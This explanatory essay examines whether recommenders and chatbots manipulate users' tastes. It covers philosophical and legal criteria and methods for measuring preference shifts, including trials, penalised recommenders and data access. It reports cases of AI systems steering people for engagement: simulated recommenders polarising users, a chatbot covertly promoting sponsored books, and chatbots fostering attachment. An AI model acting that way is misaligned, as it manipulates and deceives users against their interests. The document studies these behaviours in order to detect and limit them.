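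Being able to leave lets people correct a mistake, but only if they notice it in time. Readers in the book experiment could have ignored the chatbot, yet it affected their choices within a single conversation. Leaving also doesn't undo everything, since someone who turns off X's algorithm still follows the accounts they found through it.

Difficulty stopping counts against a system when it comes from obstacles or compulsion, but not when it comes from enjoyment. Daniel, for example, would now be sorry to give up jazz because he enjoys it. People keep coming back whether they feel compelled or enjoy it, so telling the two apart requires asking them about both.

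### Accounts written for AI

Most of these theories of manipulation started from cases of one person influencing another. Carroll and colleagues adapted them to AI systems, using four features found in existing definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Carroll and colleagues describe using a diagram of causes and effects to check whether training rewards a system for changing people. For a feed trained on long-run clicks, one path in the diagram leads from a recommendation to the user's interests, then to her later clicks and the system's reward. Any path to the reward that runs through the user's mind gives the system an incentive to influence her. The system might still never learn to act on that incentive, for example because it has too little data.

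Intent is meant to pick out the systems that use their influence on people. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand its behaviour as planning towards some objective, and they make no claim about whether it has a mind. One proposed test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender polarised users to get more clicks later. If the posts it used stopped polarising users, and the system stopped showing those posts after retraining, that would suggest intent in this sense.

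But requiring intent may excuse designers too easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out many layouts and notifications and keeps whichever increase use. It could keep some that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One answer is to hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others through recklessness, by wanting a result and not caring how they get it, and the same standard could apply to companies.

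On covertness, Carroll and colleagues argue that when people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. The claim about coercion is hard to accept. Zaire never agreed to the advertisements for baby products, but they didn't coerce her, since she still has all the options she had before.

Whether influence is harmful depends on what would have happened without it, and on someone's judgement about which changes are bad. If a recommender keeps a person moderate when she would otherwise have become more extreme, people will disagree about whether it harmed her. Some researchers try to avoid such judgements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn, because its whole purpose is to influence students.

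Ammann also asks whether the process was legitimate, rather than whether the resulting taste is good. She provisionally answers that the person should direct the change herself and be able to slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case remains in between, because Finley was passive and the company had its own commercial aims, but nobody used anything like the cult's methods.

She adds that AI could prevent legitimate changes, a danger that definitions of manipulation leave out. If every service stopped offering jazz after one refusal, people like Daniel would find it harder to become jazz lovers, even though no service had manipulated them.

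### The legal test and companies' own rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
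- It leads someone to make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that lead to significant harm.

The word "purposefully" raises the same problem about intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a draft of the law, proposes interpreting the word using Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent. Software could then act purposefully without reasoning like a human, but an accident wouldn't count. The paper also warns against relying too heavily on covertness, a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

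The legal test is much narrower than the philosophical ones. It covers a slow change in someone's tastes only if the change leads to a harmful decision. That is probably sensible for a prohibition with large fines, since courts would struggle to decide whether a company had wrongly changed someone's taste in music.

AI companies' published principles set a lower threshold. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It treats reluctance to tell people about an influence as a warning sign. It also says people should return to Claude because it gives them real value, not out of compulsion. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says the assistant shouldn't steer users to serve its own agenda, including by concealing relevant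 facts or emphasising them selectively.

These rules combine several of the criteria above and don't require significant harm. But the companies set these rules themselves, and they apply to what chatbots write, while most recommenders work by ranking. In the book experiment, the agenda belonged to the imaginary shop, and the models that promoted sponsored books when instructed to included some from both companies.

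### Four cases

The criteria lead to different conclusions about the kinds of influence that researchers have tested. For the comparison below, suppose that the playlist is a clearly labelled daily mix of a genre the listener doesn't know, from a streaming service that wants to keep its subscribers. The book comes from a chatbot instructed to promote it and to hide that it is doing so. A company has made the relationship-seeking chatbot friendlier so that people will use it more, and the political feed is like X's algorithmic one. "Yes" means the criterion counts against the influence.

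| Criterion | Unfamiliar-genre playlist | Covertly sponsored book | Relationship-seeking chatbot | Political feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Partly: the friendliness is obvious but the reason for it isn't | Partly: users know that software ranks posts, but not how |
| Misdirected judgement | No | Yes: the descriptions are lopsided | Yes, if people take it for real affection | Yes, if it makes people angrier than the facts justify |
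| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the service cares only about listening time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serves the company at the person's expense | Probably not | Yes, though the cost is small | Yes, if people become dependent | Unclear |
| People object once they know the history | Probably not | Some do | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hard to leave | No | No | Yes, for people who become attached | Easy to switch off, harder to undo |
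| Prohibited by Article 5 | No | Probably not, without significant harm | Only if it leads to significant harm | Only if it leads to significant harm |

The playlist is acceptable by every criterion except Klenk's. The service may recommend the genre without regard to whether the listener has any reason to like it, but she can hear the music and judge for herself. This indifference seems harmless, which suggests that indifference matters mainly when a system also controls what people believe about the things they are judging.

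The sponsored book is the clearest case of manipulation, yet Article 5 probably permits it. Most readers who had kept their book still kept it after learning the truth, but they had little at stake and might have resented the trick while still wanting the book. A survey would have to ask separately whether readers endorse the result and whether they endorse the method.

Whether the relationship-seeking chatbot manipulates people or helps them discover a taste depends mostly on facts that the trial didn't establish. It is openly friendly, and people who enjoy its company may be getting what they want. But if people in ordinary use came to want it more while liking it less, as some participants did, it would be hard to say they had discovered a taste. Theories that treat manipulation as hidden influence are little help here, because someone can understand why a chatbot is charming and still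 find it hard to stop using it. Approval is also a poor test, since growing attachment may be what makes people approve.

The criteria conflict most over the political feed. Marianne knows what the feed does to her and can leave whenever she likes, so it hardly counts as manipulation by the tests of hiddenness and exit, but by Klenk's test it has manipulated her all along. Noggle's test depends on how much anger the news deserves, which Marianne's friends on the left and right would judge differently.

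Some philosophers think we shouldn't look for a single definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another in various ways but don't all share any one feature. Anne Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful to identify the feature people object to. This is useful for software because each feature calls for a different remedy. The sponsored book needs an honest description and clear disclosure. Disclosure would do less for someone attached to a chatbot, who needs an easy way to stop using it and perhaps a version that doesn't express disappointment when she leaves.

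## How to measure influence on preferences

A company could try to predict whether a new recommender would change its users' tastes, or it could launch the system and measure what happened. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, the 2022 paper that Russell co-wrote, offers a way to make the prediction from records that platforms already keep.

### Predicting a shift before launch

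The researchers start with records of the lists a platform showed each user and the item she picked from each list. They train a neural network to estimate her preferences at each moment from everything she had seen and picked so far. The records don't include her actual preferences, so the researchers can't check these estimates directly. Instead, they assume a rule for how people with given preferences choose, use it to turn each estimate into a predicted choice, and adjust the network until its predictions match what users picked.

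Next, they use the network to simulate users. The new recommender offers a simulated user a list, she picks an item, the software adds it to her history, and the network estimates her preferences again. Running this simulation many times gives a range of ways her preferences could develop under a system that no real person has used.

Finally, they compare these futures with two kinds of "safe shifts", changes in preference that they trust not to be especially harmful. In the first, the user's preferences stay where they started. In the second, which they call a natural shift, her preferences develop as they would if the system picked items at random.

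The comparison asks how much more the user values the items she picks than she would have valued them after a safe shift:

distance = sum over her picks of (value to her now − value to her after a safe shift)

In symbols, this is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

where xₜ lists the features of the item she picks at step t, uₜ lists how much she values each feature under the new recommender, sₜ lists how much she would value each after a safe shift, and E is the average over simulated futures. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

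Suppose the features are jazz and pop. After a month with the new recommender, a listener's weights are 0.8 for jazz and 0.2 for pop. With random recommendations, they would have been 0.2 for jazz and 0.6 for pop. She picks two tracks.

| Track (jazz, pop) | Value to her now | Value after a safe shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure jazz (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Half jazz, half pop (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

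The distance is 0.7, nearly all of it from a track she would otherwise have cared little about.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because true preferences can be known only in a simulation. They generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each. They made users with certain preferences more predictable than others, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. They scored each recommender by the total value of the items users picked, judged by three sets of preferences.

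| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system scored 35% worse than the myopic system, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that were worthless by their original standards. By the formula above, its distance from natural preferences was 8.58, compared with 3.70 for the myopic system and 0.71 for the penalised one.

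These percentages depend on how the researchers built the score. They trained the penalised system to maximise the same three quantities, with equal weights, so it came first, as expected. On engagement alone, the order reverses. The researchers describe the penalised system's engagement as slightly lower, but it was 30% below that of the unpenalised long-horizon system, a gap that would matter to most companies. They also acknowledge choosing a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people. The result therefore shows that the method can detect such behaviour, but not how common it is.

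### Where the prediction could go wrong

The method depends on the assumed rule of choice. In the simulation, a user's chance of picking an item is proportional to how common the item is in the list, multiplied by

e^(β × value of the item to her)

where β measures how consistently she picks what she values most. Suppose a listener offered equal numbers of jazz and pop tracks picks jazz 62% of the time in January and 73% in February. Under this rule, β times the difference in value between jazz and pop has doubled, from 0.5 to 1. Her preference for jazz over pop may have doubled. Or her tastes may be the same and she has become twice as consistent, perhaps because she now knows them better, like the consumer in the model by Della Lena and colleagues. Researchers can tell these apart only by assuming a value for β.

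The paper argues that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. In its simulation, a somewhat inaccurate rule did little damage and also predicted choices less well, so a company could notice the error. That check doesn't help when two explanations predict the same choices, as in the jazz example. Habit could also cause errors, because the method would count every habitual click as a preference.

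The network's predictions can also be inaccurate when people use a system unlike those in its training data. When the researchers trained a long-horizon recommender on simulated users built from the network, the network estimated the recommender's total score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. The network still ranked this recommender below the penalised system, but a company relying on the estimate would have thought it was about twice as good as it was.

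The random recommender is a questionable stand-in for natural change. The researchers' ideal is a user who knows everything on offer and steers her own preferences, but nobody can collect data from such a person, so they use random lists. On a short-video platform, a random draw from billions of clips would consist mostly of things a user would skip, and she might leave. It would also favour whatever people upload most. If half the uploads were pranks, a "natural" user would see many pranks and might come to like them through exposure.

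Existing users pose a further difficulty because older recommenders may already have influenced their preferences. The paper's appendix suggests using a user's records to estimate her initial preferences, then simulating a different history from there. The estimate can go back only as far as the records do.

The distance also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A listener who developed a lasting love of jazz and one worn down by a service's repetition could both score 0.7, and a system trained to keep the score low would avoid both changes equally. The researchers accept this because they would rather penalise some harmless changes than miss harmful ones.

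The formula can also miss a taste that disappears. Suppose a service stops offering jazz to a jazz lover, and his weight for jazz falls from 0.9 to 0 while his weight for pop stays at 0.5. Every track he picks is now pop, which has the same weight before and after the change, so the distance is zero. This couldn't happen in the paper's simulation, where preferences are directions on a circle and losing one taste means gaining another, but real people can lose interest in something without replacing it.

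### Capping the size and speed of change

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit they call bounded influence. Like the 2022 paper, they compare a person's preferences under a system with a baseline:

gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the system and with the baseline

The system must keep the gap below a maximum, δ, at every step, and keep the sum of the gaps below a budget, B, for the whole period. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change and B to limit how much they change in total.

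The formulas as written differ slightly from what was intended. The cap δ applies to the gap itself rather than to its growth since the previous step, so a system could push someone to the limit in a day. The budget depends on how long a gap lasts as well as its size. A gap of 0.1 that lasts 100 days uses as much of the budget as a gap of 1 that lasts 10 days, so even a small permanent change will eventually exceed any budget. Limiting the largest gap, and separately how much the gap can grow in one step, would come closer to the intent.

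Using expected preferences could also hide changes. If a company averaged over all its users, a feed that made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing by the same amount would show no gap.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is more flexible about the baseline. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, but for educational software they suggest comparing the student's development with what a human tutor would have produced. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone already heading into addiction, because leaving that person alone isn't safe. Changes in preference that come from good discoveries still count toward the limit. Their framework separately requires that people endorse how they have changed, but a system that meets this requirement must still stay within the limit.

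They don't set values for δ and B, and nobody could choose sensible ones without knowing how much ordinary recommenders shift people's preferences. They suggest that researchers who can't observe preferences compare what people choose in the same fixed situation. A trial can do this with real users.

### A trial that could detect a changed taste

A music service could randomly assign each participant one of three recommenders for three months. One would be trained to maximise the chance of the next play, another to maximise listening over the following months, and the third would offer everyone the same editors' selection. Comparing either trained system with the editors' selection would test whether the trained system changes people's tastes. The two trained systems differ only in what training rewarded, so comparing them would test whether that reward affects how tastes change.

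| Part of the trial | What participants do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Use whichever recommender chance gives them | Differences that existed beforehand, and fashions or seasons that affect everyone |
| New users as well as existing ones | Join the trial either on signing up or after years of use | A null result that arises only because the service had already changed everyone |
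| Common menu with equal information | Choose from one list after reading the same notes on every artist | Differences in what the service offers, or in which artists people have heard of |
| Blind ratings | Rate unfamiliar, unlabelled recordings before and after the three months | Reputation, displayed scores and habits tied to the app |
| Washout period | Spend eight weeks with identical recommendations before a final test | Novelty, passing moods and effects that need the recommender to keep running |
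| Second choice after disclosure | Learn how their recommender worked, then choose again | Choices that people would drop once they knew what had influenced them |

A trial of a recommender should include new users because, on X, turning the algorithm on changed users' opinions, while turning it off didn't. But someone new to the service has probably used others, so the trial would measure the effect this recommender adds to that of earlier ones.

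Equal information is hard to achieve because reading about an artist teaches a listener less than hearing forty of the artist's tracks. The blind ratings partly solve this, since they measure enjoyment rather than expectations. The two tests should use different recordings so that participants don't already know the second set, and the researchers should randomise which set comes first. Both tests should also include genres that none of the recommenders promoted. If ratings of those genres rise too, participants may have become more generous raters rather than fonder of jazz.

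After each recording, participants in the trial should rate how much they enjoyed it and how much they want to hear more, because either can change without the other.

People might also change their choice after the disclosure out of annoyance, as some readers in the book experiment may have done. Smith and colleagues found that people who got explanations of a chatbot's manipulation rated it less ethical and less reliable, and they cite earlier research in which disclosing a bias backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Giving every group a true account of its own recommender, in equally neutral words, would reduce this problem. The researchers could also repeat the blind ratings after the disclosure. If people's choices change but their ratings don't, they probably object to the method but still like the music.

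### How many people it would need

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
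|---|---|
| 0.12 | about 1,090 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 |
| 0.02 | about 39,200 |

Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations when they switched on X's algorithm. Even a much smaller average effect, such as 0.02, could mean that 2% of people changed by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. A trial should therefore measure how changes vary between people as well as the average.

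If a quarter of participants drop out, researchers need to recruit about 1,450 per group to detect an effect of 0.12. If starting and final ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting ratings cuts the required number by about half. Testing whether new users respond differently from existing ones requires many more people. A comparison of two recommenders needs about 2,180 people in each of four groups, or 8,720 in total, to detect a difference of 0.12 between the effects on new and existing users.

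If a recommender drives away people who dislike what it offers, testing only the remaining users biases the results, even with a larger sample. Researchers would need to keep testing people who stop using the service, and would probably need to pay them for it.

### Giving everyone the same system afterwards

Technology companies already run trials with something like a washout period. Engineers at Google wanted to know whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, made them less likely to click on ads in future, an effect they call ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why they couldn't measure this with an ordinary A/B test, in which one group gets system A and another gets system B. The two groups see different ads, so they click at different rates from the first day. A slow change in the users is usually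 much smaller than that immediate difference, which also varies with the season and with other updates.

The engineers give both groups the same system before the test, to check that the groups behave alike, and again after it. Since both groups then see advertisements chosen in the same way, any remaining difference in clicking must come from what happened to them during the test.

This method measures the change only at the end, so the researchers added a way to follow it as it happens. Each day, they took a fresh random sample of the users who normally got system A and showed them system B for that day only. They then compared that sample with people who had been using B all along. Both groups saw B that day, so a difference between them reflected their different histories.

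In ten such tests, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve that was roughly

change after time t = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

with the same learning rate, k, in each test. If half the change happened in the first month, a one-week test would capture only about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the change depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on, including how relevant they were and how good the pages behind them were. Good ones made people more willing to click later.

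Google's experiments identified users by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser. People who keep their cookies for months may be unusual, but the engineers reply that a flaw in the cookies wouldn't explain why the quality of the advertisements predicted the results. Their measurements show lasting changes in behaviour, but someone who stops clicking on bad advertisements may have learned that they are bad without any change in taste.

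Google also acted on its findings by changing its advertising auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each advertisement, and by cutting the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. This is a documented case of a company measuring how its system changed people and redesigning the system because the change affected its business. The incentive happened to favour fewer and better advertisements, but a company could use the same method to find which changes in its users would increase engagement, and train a recommender to produce them.

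Running the same software for everyone during the washout isn't enough for a personalised recommender, because the trial would have changed what the software recommends to each person, as with Luo and colleagues' celebrity videos. Before the washout, the researchers would have to reset people's histories to the day the trial began, remove any accounts they had followed since, and switch to a copy of the software trained on older data. Showing everyone the same list would be simpler.

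Some platforms also withhold new features from a group of users for long periods. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook, which runs thousands of tests a day, uses such a "holdout" group to measure their combined effect. Surveying the tastes of a holdout group would be a cheap way to look for changes that take years, though it would compare a new recommender with an old one rather than with no recommender.

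### Who has the data

Only the platforms have complete records of what they offered, what people did and which test group each person was in. Outside researchers have lost some of the access they once had. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British expert group concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

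Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers two kinds of data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025): data that anyone can see on the site, such as public posts, and internal data, which could include what the platform recommended to each user. To get internal data, researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it won't, and can take longer if it gives reasons. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025.

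The research must also concern a "systemic risk" to the EU. The listed risks include harm to elections, children, consumer protection and mental well-being. A study of whether a feed makes teenagers compulsive users would easily qualify, but one of whether a streaming service makes people like jazz probably wouldn't, unless the researchers could connect it to one of the listed harms.

In practice, little internal data had reached researchers by autumn 2026. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. She reported that regulators had not yet approved any application for internal data, and that the catalogues in which platforms are supposed to list what they hold were superficial. A study covering several platforms needs a separate application for each. *Research Opportunities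 and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot programme, also describes significant barriers.

Chatbots are starting to come under the same rules. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). The duties, including data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Researchers may therefore be able to study product recommendations from searches before they can study conversations with a chatbot used as a companion.

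Even full access under Article 40 would give researchers only existing data. The article doesn't require platforms to assign users at random, withhold a recommender from new users or ask anyone to rate unlabelled recordings. Researchers might benefit most from requesting the results of tests that platforms have already run, which researchers asked for when the EU was drafting the detailed rules. If they also had a list of who was in each group and the users' consent, they could collect blind ratings of the recordings themselves.

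A team could also run a trial without a platform's help by paying volunteers to use one setting or another, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. Large platforms in the EU must offer a version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, and volunteers using that version could serve as the comparison group. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says platforms must not steer people away from it. The board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) add that a platform shouldn't keep collecting data to profile someone while she uses that version. The researchers would then need their own record of what each volunteer saw and chose, for example from a browser extension, and a separate test of what she enjoyed.
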